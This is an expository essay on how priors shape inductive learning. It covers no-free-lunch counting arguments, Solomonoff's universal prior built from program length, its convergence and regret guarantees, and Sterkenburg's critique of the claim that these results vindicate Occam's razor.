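# Inductive priors and simplicity in universal prediction: how the choice of prior shapes what an AGI learns

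## Why every learner needs a prior

Inductive inference is reasoning from what a learner has observed to what it has not, such as predicting the next letter of a text from the letters before it. Logic alone cannot determine the prediction, because any finite set of observations fits many different continuations. A learner that expects one continuation more than another must therefore have some preference of its own. Statisticians call the explicit form of this preference a prior, which is the set of weights a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees the data.

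Priors usually come from knowledge of the subject, as when a forecaster bases one on the local climate. Choosing a prior is harder for a learner meant to handle any subject, which is the aim of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal prior for such a learner. It includes every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives shorter programs more weight. Some advocates think it may solve the problem of induction. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) contrasts this with a common view among Bayesian philosophers, that a prior expresses assumptions nobody can justify absolutely.

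### Predicting the next symbol

The standard task is to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s that arrives one symbol at a time. Before each symbol arrives, the learner assigns a probability to 0 and to 1. After seeing 010101, it might assign 90% to 0 and 10% to 1. A predictor is any exact rule that gives these probabilities after every possible finite string. The task also covers text, images and measurements, since computers store them as strings of bits.

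Bayes' rule turns a prior into predictions. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and a learner gives each hypothesis a prior weight of 1/2. Three tosses come up heads. A fair coin does that with probability 1/8 and a two-headed coin with probability 1; statisticians call these numbers likelihoods. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by its likelihood, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

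posterior weight of H = (prior weight of H × likelihood of the data under H) ÷ (the sum of such products over all hypotheses)

The two-headed coin ends with a posterior weight of 8/9. For the next toss, the learner averages the two hypotheses' predictions by their new weights, which gives heads a probability of 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18. A second learner starts with a weight of only 1/1000 on the two-headed coin and sees the same three tosses. It ends with a posterior weight under 1% on that coin and gives heads a probability of about 0.504. Both learners calculated correctly, and they disagree only because their priors differ.

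Log loss is a score for comparing predictors, measured in bits. It equals minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/4 gives two, and full confidence in the right symbol gives zero. Full confidence in the wrong symbol gives infinite loss, which is a good reason never to give a live possibility zero weight. Regret is how much more total log loss a predictor has than a rival on the same data. If the coin is two-headed, a rival certain of this has zero loss. The learner who began by giving that hypothesis probability 1/2 has a total regret of at most one bit, however long the tossing goes on, while the regret of the learner who began at 1/1000 can reach almost ten.

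Many learners contain no explicit probabilities over hypotheses. A routine that fits a straight line to any set of points has no explicit prior, yet it favours straight lines. The wider term "inductive bias" covers anything in a learner that makes it favour some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well.

A program is a finite list of exact instructions, which computers store as a string of bits whose length we can count. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program written for any other computer, once given a translator. A laptop running a game from a 1980s console does this with an emulator, which reads the console's instructions and carries out equivalent ones. Universal machines matter for prediction because once we choose one, "every hypothesis a program can express" has a definite meaning, which is every hypothesis that machine can compute.

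### The counting argument

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) opens with an example in which someone guesses on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, based only on the mornings before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing, since a rule has to fix a guess for each of seven possible records: the empty one, two after one day, and four after two days.

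Each of the 128 rules guesses every morning correctly in one history, makes one mistake in three histories, makes two in another three, and is wrong every morning in the last. These counts are the same for every rule because each morning one outcome matches the rule's guess and the other doesn't, so each pattern of right and wrong guesses occurs in exactly one history. A rule that predicts tasty oatmeal will continue therefore has the same record, over all eight histories, as a rule that predicts it will stop.

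The same thing happens with functions, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves in a finite setting. If an unknown function gives one of k values to each of n inputs, and a learner has seen its values at m of them, then exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations. At any unseen input, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these take each possible value.

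The proof counts the functions that fit the data. The data fix the function's values at the m observed inputs. At each of the other n − m inputs, the function can take any of k values regardless of the rest, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit. For any one unseen input, each possible value is taken by kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions. Since all the functions that fit produce identical data, a learner with nothing else to go on must give the same answer for all of them. If it names a single value for the unseen input, it is right for exactly one in k of the functions.

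### Nineteen numbers

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland work through an example with n = k = 19, in which an unknown function maps each number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. The learner sees that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict what it maps 0 to.

Sixteen inputs remain unobserved, so 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the three observations. For each value from 0 to 18, 19¹⁵ of these functions, about 15 quintillion, send 0 to that value. If every function has equal prior weight, each value has probability 19¹⁵/19¹⁶, or 1/19, the same as before any data came in. The three observations have eliminated all but one in 6,859 of the functions, but the learner still knows nothing about the output for 0.

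Most people would still guess 0, because the identity function, f(x) = x, fits so neatly. Ebtekar and colleagues set a rival against it:

g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

Arithmetic here wraps around at 19, as a clock's does at 12, so g expands to x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9. The added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so g fits the observations perfectly. At 0, g equals 9.

A statistician's preference for small families of functions does not settle the choice between the identity and g. Small families guard against overfitting, in which a large family fits a few points by luck and then fails on new ones. The identity belongs to a small family, since this arithmetic has only 361 straight lines, against 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. But there are also only 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, and that family contains g and not the identity. Each of the two small families has exactly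 one member that passes through the three points, and these two members disagree about 0. The cubic family looks rigged because its leading terms are copied from g, but someone with no prior preference for lines would have no grounds to object. Choosing a small family also gives no protection against underfitting, where the family contains nothing close to the truth.

Among polynomials of degree two or less, only the identity fits the three observations, so the answer at 0 is settled. If degree three is also allowed, nineteen polynomials fit, one for each multiple of the added product. Their values at 0 are all different, so equal weights again give each answer a probability of 1/19. The prediction therefore depends on the maximum degree allowed, and the observations don't help choose it. Preferring low degree isn't a safe general rule either. The function that rounds each number down to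 a multiple of ten can be described in a few words, but in this arithmetic no polynomial of degree below ten matches it. Choosing between the identity and g resembles Nelson Goodman's riddle about which of many fitting patterns to project.

### Learning how to learn

Ebtekar and colleagues show that a learner can't justify preferring lines, or other smooth and regular answers, solely because such answers were right in past problems. Their counting argument holds even if the learner eventually finds out the entire function behind every past problem.

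Learning which bias to have is another learning problem, so it also needs a bias. We can give each of the 19¹⁹ functions on the nineteen numbers a serial number. A run of problems is then a function from each problem's position in the run to the serial number of its answer. The learner has seen the early values of this function and must predict the next one, so the counting argument applies again. Even if the first thousand answers were all straight lines, the possible continuations of the run would still split evenly over all 19¹⁹ functions for problem 1,001.

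Evolution seems to offer a way to learn without a prior, since our distant ancestors were microbes that presumably knew very little. Ebtekar and colleagues test this idea on a toy model in which an infinite population of creatures inhabits the nineteen-number world, each hard-wired to compute some function. Every day brings one input, and a creature survives only if its output equals the input. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, so the survivors are exactly the creatures whose functions fit those three points. The test is whether they do better than chance when a new input arrives on the fourth day.

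How many survive day four depends entirely on the first generation. Selection acts like Bayes' rule, with the initial population as the prior and the survivors as the posterior. If the first generation was an even mix of all functions, one in nineteen survives day four, the same rate as if there had been no selection on earlier days. If those computing the identity function were common from the start, most may survive. Real evolution, according to the paper, started from an uneven mix because randomly jumbled matter forms simple computing arrangements more often than intricate ones. This is a plausible account of where a first bias could come from, but it places the source in physics and chemistry, with experience only sharpening a bias that already existed.

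### The assumption inside the average

David Hume argued in 1739 that no argument can show that unobserved cases resemble observed ones without already assuming that they do (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Problem of Induction*). David Wolpert gave this problem a mathematical form for machine learning in the early 1990s. The best-known version appears in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996), which shows that, loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms there are as many targets on which the first makes fewer errors on unseen cases as targets on which the second does.

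Wolpert gives the example of cross-validation, which holds back part of the data and keeps whichever algorithm predicts that part best, and anti-cross-validation, which keeps whichever predicts it worst. Averaged over all targets, the two do equally well. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, notes that nobody has formalised the assumption that would favour cross-validation.

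Learners come out equal in such results because every function is counted once, which amounts to assuming a uniform prior. The results do not show that all learners are equally good in the actual world, and Wolpert never claimed that they do. A uniform prior is a strong assumption. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. Under a uniform prior over all possible histories of its colour, green is as likely as blue tomorrow. For endless sequences of 0s and 1s, the assumption is even stronger. The uniform prior gives probability 1 to the set of sequences that no program can generate, so a learner who adopts it is certain, before seeing the first symbol, that there is no computable pattern to find.

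A learner can treat all possibilities alike only after someone specifies what the possibilities are. Suppose someone draws balls from an urn of black and white ones, putting each back, and the first hundred are white. A uniform prior over sequences of colours gives white a probability of 1/2 on the next draw. A uniform prior over the proportion of white balls in the urn gives it 101/102, by a formula that Laplace published in 1814. Both priors are uniform, but the earlier draws change the prediction only under the second.

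In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) denies that he assumes a random universe. He argues that the uniform average is a mathematical tool, not a belief about the world, and that algorithms also tie when one averages over all possible priors. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz (2023) objects in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* that an even average over priors is just a uniform prior one level up. He seems to be right about the mathematics, since by symmetry that average gives every function the same expected weight. Wolpert's narrower point still holds. Knowing that the real world is not uniform is not enough to choose between two algorithms, because the world could depart from uniformity in a direction that favours either one.

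A learner needs a bias whichever side of this exchange is right. Without averaging over possible worlds, Sterkenburg and Grünwald derive the weaker statement that for any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well. In the example of the nineteen numbers, if the truth is g, a learner that leans towards the identity fails and one that leans towards g succeeds.

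The theorems also don't cover every comparison between learners. Learners tie when they are scored by number of mistakes, but not when they are scored by log loss. In a world of fair coin flips, a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 incurs a loss of one bit per symbol, and a predictor that ever assigns a different probability has a higher loss on average. Wolpert stresses that there are "free lunches" when one looks at how the errors of different learners are related, instead of scoring each learner in isolation. The learner who gave each coin hypothesis a weight of 1/2 has a guarantee of this kind. On any sequence of tosses, its total log loss stays within one bit of that of the better hypothesis, though it may still predict badly if both hypotheses do.

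## The universal prior and its weighting by program length

Solomonoff's universal prior extends the two-coin learner's kind of guarantee to every hypothesis that a program can express. There are infinitely many such hypotheses, so their weights must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Solomonoff based the weights on program length, with each extra bit halving a program's weight.

### Programs that mark their own end

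Weighting each program by 2^(−length) doesn't work if every string of bits counts as a program, because the total weight is infinite. The two one-bit strings have weight 1/2 each, which adds up to 1. The four two-bit strings have weight 1/4 each, which adds another 1, and the strings of each greater length also add 1.

The remedy is to allow only self-delimiting programs, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. The machine reads a program bit by bit, and the bits themselves determine where it ends. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes a scheme that puts a program's length in front of it. For example, the length of the eight-bit program 10110010 is 1000 in binary, which has four digits, so the full code is 11110 1000 10110010. The four 1s before the first 0 give the number of digits in the length, the next four bits give the length,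 and the program follows. The scheme adds nine bits here, and only 21 for a program of a thousand bits.

Self-delimiting programs obey Kraft's inequality, in which ℓ(p) is the length of program p and the sum runs over all programs:

Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) ≤ 1

If we toss a fair coin forever, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the record begins with a particular program p with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)). It can't begin with two different programs, because the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer, which a prefix-free set of programs doesn't allow. The probabilities of all the programs therefore add up to at most 1.

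Kolmogorov complexity uses such programs to measure how complicated an object is. We first pick one universal machine, U, as the reference machine on which to measure length. The complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A typical record of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than one containing the whole record. The definition also covers sources, which are processes that generate data, random or not: K(source) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the source. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, notes that changing the reference machine alters K by at most a constant that is the same for all strings,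 and that no program can compute K exactly.

### Random bits as programs

The universal prior, M, assigns a probability to every finite string x. Imagine feeding the reference machine an endless series of fair coin tosses as its program. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. The machine used here reads its input from left to right and never erases what it has printed, and its programs need not stop. As a formula:

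M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x

A program is minimal if removing any bits from its end stops it from producing x. Including only minimal programs keeps the sum from counting the same program many times with irrelevant bits attached.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains by counting why each extra bit halves a program's weight. Suppose some program of at most 20 bits generates the data, and all 20-bit strings are equally likely. We can pad a 12-bit program to the full length in 2⁸ = 256 ways without changing its output, but a 13-bit program in only 128 ways. The shorter program therefore gets twice the weight, even though no string was favored at the start. Letting the maximum length grow without limit gives M.

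The no-free-lunch results also assume indifference, but between possible data, whereas M assumes indifference between possible programs. The universal machine converts this into very unequal probabilities for data. Using the machine therefore replaces the no-free-lunch assumption with a different one, which is a more exact description than Hutter's claim that it defeats the negative results.

A string can also have a high M because many programs print it, even if none is especially short. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, quotes Solomonoff's original wording, which favours strings with short descriptions, many descriptions or both.

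### The same prior as a mixture

A different construction starts from a list of sources ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on, where νᵢ(x) is the probability that source number i produces data beginning with x. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the standard definition:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(i)) νᵢ(x), summed over all i

This is the averaging that the learner did with two coins, now over an infinite list and with prior weights of 2^(−K).

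The two constructions can agree even though each program in M has a fixed output and many of the sources in ξ are random. The early bits of the machine's input select a source, and the later bits supply its randomness. For example, suppose six particular bits make the machine copy the rest of its input to its output. The rest of the input is random, so the output is a series of fair coin tosses. To print a given string of n symbols this way, the machine has to receive those six bits and then exactly those n symbols, which has probability 2⁻⁶ × 2⁻ⁿ. The fair coin's term in the mixture is the same number, a prior weight of 2⁻⁶ multiplied by a likelihood of 2⁻ⁿ.

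Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that M exactly equals a mixture in which each entry in the list of sources has weight 2^(−length), where length is that of the self-delimiting code by which the reference machine identifies the entry. They also proved the converse, that any mixture that gives every source a positive weight, by a rule that an algorithm can approximate from below, is the M of some universal machine. The two constructions therefore define the same family of priors.

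For a fixed machine, M and the mixture with weights 2^(−K) are always within a constant factor of each other. If that factor is 1,024, their total log losses on the same data differ by at most ten bits, no matter how long the data is. They can still give different probabilities for a particular symbol.

M also doesn't determine the weight of each hypothesis. A fair coin is an even mixture of two other sources, one that prints 0 first and one that prints 1 first, with both tossing a fair coin after that. Moving weight from the coin equally to these two sources changes no prediction. The discussion under *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* includes a similar example with three machines. People who speak of "the" universal prior may mean the probabilities of data or the weights of hypotheses, and moving weight this way changes only the weights.

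### An alternating sequence

Suppose the data are 010101… and consider just two hypotheses, "repeat 01" and "fair coin". Let their programs be 12 and 6 bits long. These lengths are assumed, since the true ones depend on the reference machine. The coin starts with 64 times the weight of the pattern. Each symbol that fits the pattern halves the coin's product of weight and likelihood and leaves the pattern's unchanged.

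| Symbols seen | "Repeat 01" | "Fair coin" | Odds, pattern to coin | Probability that the next symbol fits the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2⁻¹² | 2⁻⁶ | 1 to 64 | 0.508 |
| 6 | 2⁻¹² | 2⁻¹² | 1 to 1 | 0.750 |
| 12 | 2⁻¹² | 2⁻¹⁸ | 64 to 1 | 0.992 |

The pattern requires 12 bits in total, while the coin requires 6 bits plus one for every symbol. After six symbols both totals are 12 bits, so the odds are even and the next symbol fits the pattern with probability 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

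If the thirteenth symbol is 1 instead of 0, the pattern's weight falls to zero and the coin has all the weight. In the full prior, other programs would also gain weight, such as one that prints 01 six times and then only 1s. These programs start with lower weights because they must specify where the pattern changes.

### Probability that goes missing

An ordinary probability distribution gives a string x exactly as much probability as its two continuations x0 and x1 have together. M satisfies only

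M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x)

Mathematicians call a function with this property a semimeasure. The shortfall comes from programs that print x and then either halt or run forever without printing anything more. These programs contribute to M(x), but not to M(x0) or M(x1).

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a simple semimeasure that behaves like a source that prints nothing half the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin forever. It assigns probability 1/4 to sequences beginning with 0 and 1/4 to those beginning with 1, so the two probabilities sum to 1/2 instead of 1. Removing all such sources from the mixture would fix this, but no algorithm can identify every one of them.

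M has a shortfall after every string. For each program that prints a string x of length n and continues, a slightly longer program runs it until it has printed n symbols and then stops. Wood and colleagues use this to prove that M loses at least a fixed multiple of 2^(−K(n)) of its remaining probability after x. They also construct a semimeasure that has no shortfall at the first symbol, because it gives each of the two possible symbols a probability of exactly 1/2. It therefore can't be the M of any machine, but for each source, it still gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the source gives it. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes such semimeasures as having the same optimality properties as M without being Solomonoff priors.

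The missing probability can be read as the chance that the sequence ends, which in work on agents becomes a chance of death. It can also be read as a sign that some predictors in the mixture have stopped giving predictions. The second reading looks safer. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and Sterkenburg adds that if symbols can encode any event, they can also encode the end of the world, so missing probability isn't needed to represent it.

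Solomonoff's own repair, called normalisation, divides M(x0) and M(x1) by their sum so that the two predictions add up to 1. This can only raise the probability of the symbol that comes next, so the upper bounds on M's log loss also hold for the normalised version.

### Dominance, regret and errors

M's main guarantees follow from a property called dominance. If a source ν has weight w in the mixture, then for every string x

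M(x) ≥ w × ν(x)

M(x) is at least w × ν(x) because M(x) is a sum of non-negative terms and w × ν(x) is one of them.

The limit on regret follows by taking logarithms. A predictor's probabilities for successive symbols multiply to give its probability for the whole string, so its total log loss is minus the logarithm of that product. Dominance then gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + log₂(1/w)

M's regret against ν is therefore at most log₂(1/w) bits, which is K(ν) bits when w = 2^(−K(ν)). This bound holds on every sequence, including ones that ν did not generate. In the alternating example, M's total loss never exceeds that of "repeat 01" by more than 12 bits, or that of "fair coin" by more than 6.

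Laplace's rule for the urn of black and white balls has no such fixed limit on its total loss when every ball is white. Its loss on n white balls is log₂(n + 1) bits, which reaches about 20 after a million draws and keeps growing. A related weakness is that the rule can never confirm that all the balls are white. After a hundred white balls, it gives a probability of only 1/2 to the next 101 all being white, and it gives zero probability to all future balls being white, however many white balls have been drawn. Hutter traces this to the uniform prior over proportions, which gives zero probability to a proportion of exactly 100% white. M gives "always white" a positive weight, so evidence can confirm it.

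Dominance also helps with some sources that no program can compute, such as a coin whose bias is an incomputable number. Laplace's rule is a computable predictor, so the mixture includes it. M's loss on the coin therefore exceeds the rule's loss by at most the rule's complexity, which is small.

For a deterministic sequence, we can also bound the number of mistakes. Suppose the learner always guesses the symbol that M makes more probable. If the guess is wrong, the programs that predicted the actual symbol had at most half of the remaining weight, so at least half of it disappears. The weight was at most 1 to begin with, so after e errors at most 2⁻ᵉ remains. The shortest program that prints the true sequence is never eliminated, and its weight is 2⁻ᴷ. Hence 2⁻ᵉ is at least 2⁻ᴷ, so the learner makes at most K errors.

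M can therefore make at most 12 errors on the alternating sequence. A mixture of only the pattern and the coin would make none, because the coin never favours either symbol. The limit is higher for M because it also contains all the other programs, many of which predict something else at first. Hutter also shows that the probability M does not assign to the correct symbol, summed over the whole infinite sequence, is at most K × ln 2, or about 8.3 here.

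### Convergence on random sources

Nobody can avoid wrong guesses about a fair coin, so for random sources the sensible goal is to match the true probabilities. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that M does this for every computable source. Let μ be the true source. At each symbol, take the difference between M's probability and μ's for each possible outcome, square these differences and add them. Rathmanner and Hutter state the result as

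expected total of these squared differences, over all symbols ≤ K(μ) × ln 2 + a constant

*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* proves the bound on squared error in three steps. At each symbol, the squared error is at most the expected extra log loss of M over μ, measured with natural logarithms. These expected extra losses add up to the expected regret on the whole sequence. Dominance limits this regret to K(μ) bits, apart from the constant, and multiplying by ln 2 converts bits to natural-log units.

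Because the total is finite, the errors shrink towards zero with probability 1. For a fair coin with weight 2⁻⁶, the total is at most 6 × ln 2, or about 4.16. Each probability error of more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so on average M makes fewer than 416 errors that large in the entire infinite sequence.

The theorem limits the total error, but it doesn't determine when the error occurs. Suppose a source prints a million 0s and then starts alternating, and its shortest program is 40 bits long. M will make at most 40 errors. Some of them will very probably come right after the change, when M has been predicting correctly for a million symbols. Hutter states that after a fixed number of observations, the total bounds give no guarantee about the next one. The learner also can't work out how many more errors the bound allows, because it doesn't know the complexity of the true source.

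Hutter found a weaker result about single predictions. After a run of n ones, M's probability that the next bit is 0 is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. For most n this is below 1/n, but it rises when n is a simple number. M gives a 0 a higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a program that prints exactly a million ones and then a 0 is shorter. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that this seems strange, but reply that the probability is tiny in both cases, and that a learner unsure of the exact count would average over nearby values and smooth out the peaks.

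A bound based on a source's complexity can also far exceed the number of errors still to come. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a sequence that repeats one image of about a million bits. The total bound allows M an enormous number of errors. But after one complete copy, specifying the source given the data so far takes only the few bits needed to express "repeat this image". A bound on future errors uses this conditional complexity, plus a small term for the number of symbols seen, so it allows few further errors.

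### Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Levin

Around 1958 Solomonoff joined the Zator Company full time, a small, mostly military-funded research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. The company issued his preliminary report on inductive inference in 1960, and the full theory appeared four years later. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) set out four models of prediction and admitted that "few rigorous results are presented". One model was a mixture of all computable sources, which he noted no program could compute.

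Andrey Kolmogorov independently reached the same measure of complexity in 1965. According to Sterkenburg, he was trying to define what makes a finite sequence random, which the usual definition of probability as a long-run frequency couldn't do. Gregory Chaitin published the idea independently in 1969. The measure is named after Kolmogorov, although Solomonoff's version came first.

Leonid Levin made the universal prior mathematically rigorous in work published with Alexander Zvonkin in 1970. No algorithm can list all and only the computable probability distributions, so Levin enlarged the class to all semimeasures that an algorithm can approximate from below. An algorithm can list these, and their mixture also belongs to the class. Hutter's *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* credits Levin with fixing a flaw in Solomonoff's definition of M.

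### Epicurus and Ockham

Rathmanner and Hutter present the universal prior as a reconciliation of two old maxims. Epicurus, writing around 300 BC, advised keeping every theory that is consistent with the observations. Ockham's razor, in their version, is to keep only the simplest. A learner can't follow both if it has to accept or reject each theory, but it can come close by assigning weights, keeping every hypothesis above zero and giving more weight to those with short programs. Despite the razor's name, Sterkenburg points out that Ockham and his contemporaries considered the principle well established and thought it went back at least to Aristotle.

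The puzzle of the nineteen numbers shows what each maxim contributes. The identity and the cubic g both fit the three observations, so the data don't change the ratio of their weights. The identity has the shorter program in any ordinary programming language. If g needs ten more bits, the identity has 1,024 times g's weight, and the learner strongly prefers the identity's answer of 0 to g's answer of 9. But g stays in the mixture. If the next observation is a 9, the identity drops out and g's share of the weight grows, which could not happen if the learner had discarded g.

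The same weighting applies to theories that someone invents after seeing the data. Ordinary Bayesian methods offer no clear rule for the prior weight of such a theory, but under the universal prior it already had a weight, set by its length. Hutter notes that a theory that fits only because someone built the observations into it will be about as complex as the observations, so it will have a very low weight if they are complex.

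Rathmanner and Hutter see the universal prior M as a fundamental justification of Ockham's razor, because its preference for short programs follows from treating bit strings of equal length as equally likely. However, the proof of dominance requires only that each source have a positive weight, which reflects Epicurus's principle of keeping every hypothesis consistent with the data. Program length determines the size of that weight, so whether the guarantees depend on simplicity itself is a separate question.

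## Whether simplicity itself makes the predictions good

Some writers treat Solomonoff's convergence theorem as a proof that simplicity leads to truth. The standard textbook, by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, presents such results as the missing proof that whatever compresses the data well also predicts well. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, reconstructs the reasoning as an argument with two premises:

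1. Universal predictors favour data with short descriptions.
2. Universal predictors converge on the true probabilities in essentially every case.

The conclusion is that predictors that favour short descriptions converge on the truth in "essentially every case", meaning for every source whose probabilities an algorithm can approximate from below. Sterkenburg calls these sources effective, and they include all the computable ones. If the argument works, Occam's razor is more than a matter of taste or convenience, because a learner that follows it will end up predicting well.

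### Convergence with the weights swapped

The second premise is a theorem, but its proof relies only on dominance, which holds whenever the true source has positive weight. Sterkenburg points out that the same kind of bound therefore holds for every Bayesian mixture over a countable list of sources, with any positive weights.

Suppose that, of the earlier examples, "repeat 01" has a weight of 2⁻¹² and the source that prints a million 0s before it starts alternating has a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰. A contrary learner swaps these two weights and keeps the rest, so it gives the more complicated source 2²⁸, or about 270 million, times the weight of the simpler one. It still converges on both sources, and on every other computable source, because all its weights are positive. Only the limits on its regret change, to 40 bits against "repeat 01" and 12 bits against the other source.

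Sterkenburg therefore restates the argument without the word "simplicity". Universal predictors assume that the source is effective, and they are reliable if it is. That is true, but any Bayesian learner is reliable under its own assumptions, so the argument doesn't support Occam's razor in particular.

A defender could answer that effectiveness is itself a kind of simplicity. Sterkenburg allows that every assumption is a simplicity assumption in a weak sense, since it rules out some possibilities. But someone would have to show why effectiveness deserves that label more than other assumptions do. Even then, the predictions would converge because the assumption was true, regardless of what kind of assumption it was.

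### Biased coins and convenient codes

The first premise depends on how one writes the predictors down. Shorter programs are more probable in M because the reference machine's input comes from tosses of a fair coin. But Sterkenburg proved in 2017 that other random sources give exactly the same family of predictors, taken over all suitable universal machines. The source can be a coin that lands 0 nine times in ten, or any other computable random source that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. Sterkenburg calls this a representation theorem because it links different ways of writing the same predictors, including as mixtures of sources.

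When the coin is biased, a shorter input is not always more probable. If the coin gives 0 with probability 0.9, an input of twenty 0s has probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, while an input consisting of a single 1 has probability 0.1. Changing the coin changes the predictions of any one machine, but some other machine makes the same predictions with the biased coin as the first made with a fair one. Roughly speaking, a machine can convert biased tosses into fair ones before it uses them.

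Defenders have reason to prefer the fair coin because it treats all programs of the same length alike. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) uses this idea to prove Ockham's razor. It assumes that all computable universes exist and that we are equally likely to be in the universe generated by any program, an assumption it describes as having no built-in bias towards simple theories. It then derives that the simplest theory consistent with our observations is the most likely to predict correctly. The derivation seems sound, but equal probability for programs is a substantial premise. The convergence theorem doesn't require it, since the theorem also holds for a learner that starts from biased coin tosses.

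"Simplicity" could also be defined to fit any preference. The converse of Kraft's inequality guarantees that, for any weights that add up to at most 1, there is a self-delimiting code in which a hypothesis of weight w has a codeword of log₂(1/w) bits, rounded up. In the puzzle of the nineteen numbers, a learner could give the cubic g a weight of 1/4 and the identity function a weight of 1/1,024. It could then be said to follow Occam's razor, under a code that uses two bits for g and ten for the identity. Sterkenburg concludes that the advice to weight hypotheses by simplicity is empty until someone specifies which codes are legitimate.

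### How weights affect speed

Convergence is a weak requirement, and the weights determine how soon it happens. On the sequence 010101…, a learner with the original weights reaches even odds between "repeat 01" and the fair coin after six symbols. The contrary learner, which gives the pattern a weight of only 2⁻⁴⁰, needs 34. That difference matters when data is limited.

This reply is correct, but it makes the value of simplicity depend on what the world is like. The weights have a fixed total, so a learner can learn some sources faster only by learning others more slowly. Suppose there are two sources, one simple and one complicated, with weights 15/16 and 1/16. The limits on regret are then about 0.09 bits and 4 bits. If the simple source occurs 15 times in 16, the average limit is 0.34 bits, which is lower than the 1 bit that equal weights would give. If the two sources occur equally often,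 the average is about 2.05 bits, and equal weights do better. In general, the average limit is lowest when the weights match the frequencies of the sources. A preference for short programs therefore speeds up learning to the extent that sources with short programs are common, and the convergence theorem doesn't establish how common they are.

### Why weights must shrink

Another defence is that a preference for simplicity is unavoidable. A commenter on *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes*, an essay critical of Solomonoff's prior, argues that if strings can be any length, every distribution over them has to favour shorter ones "in much the same way", because otherwise its probabilities would sum to infinity.

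Part of this is easy to prove. If the weights add up to at most 1, no more than a thousand hypotheses can have a weight of 1/1,000 or higher. Similarly, for any positive threshold, however small, only finitely many programs can have a weight at or above it, so beyond some length every program's weight is below it. Every prior over all programs, including the contrary learner's, penalises length in this sense.

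The proof puts few limits on the choice of prior. It doesn't determine the order of any two particular hypotheses, so a prior can reverse the order of the million shortest programs and still be consistent with it. It doesn't fix how quickly the weights shrink, either. A prior could pick one program of 10 bits, one of 100, one of 1,000 and so on, and give them weights of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The chosen program of a million bits would then have a weight of 1/128, compared with 2^(−1,000,000) if weight halved with every bit. The proof also works for any other ranking with finitely many hypotheses at each level, such as length in a different programming language, so it can't show that one ranking is right. And it doesn't apply when there are only finitely many hypotheses. The 19¹⁹ functions on the nineteen numbers can all have equal weight, which caused the problem in that example.

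The phrase "in much the same way" is therefore too strong. The sum forces the weights towards zero eventually, but a learner needn't prefer the identity to g.

### Few rules or simple rules

Machine learning also has a proof of Occam's razor, and it has drawn a similar objection. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner sees random examples labelled according to an unknown rule and tries to find, with high probability, a rule that is nearly right. In 1987 Anselm Blumer and three colleagues proved that a learner succeeds efficiently if it can quickly find a fairly short rule that fits the examples. The rule can be longer when there are more examples, but its length must grow more slowly than their number. They called such a learner an Occam algorithm.

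The proof works by counting rules. If a rule is wrong on more than 10% of cases, the chance that it fits 200 random examples is less than 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion. If the learner chooses from a million rules, the chance that any rule this bad fits all the examples is below 1 in 1,000. Short rules help because there are few of them, and any other set of a million rules would give the same guarantee if the learner fixed it before seeing the examples.

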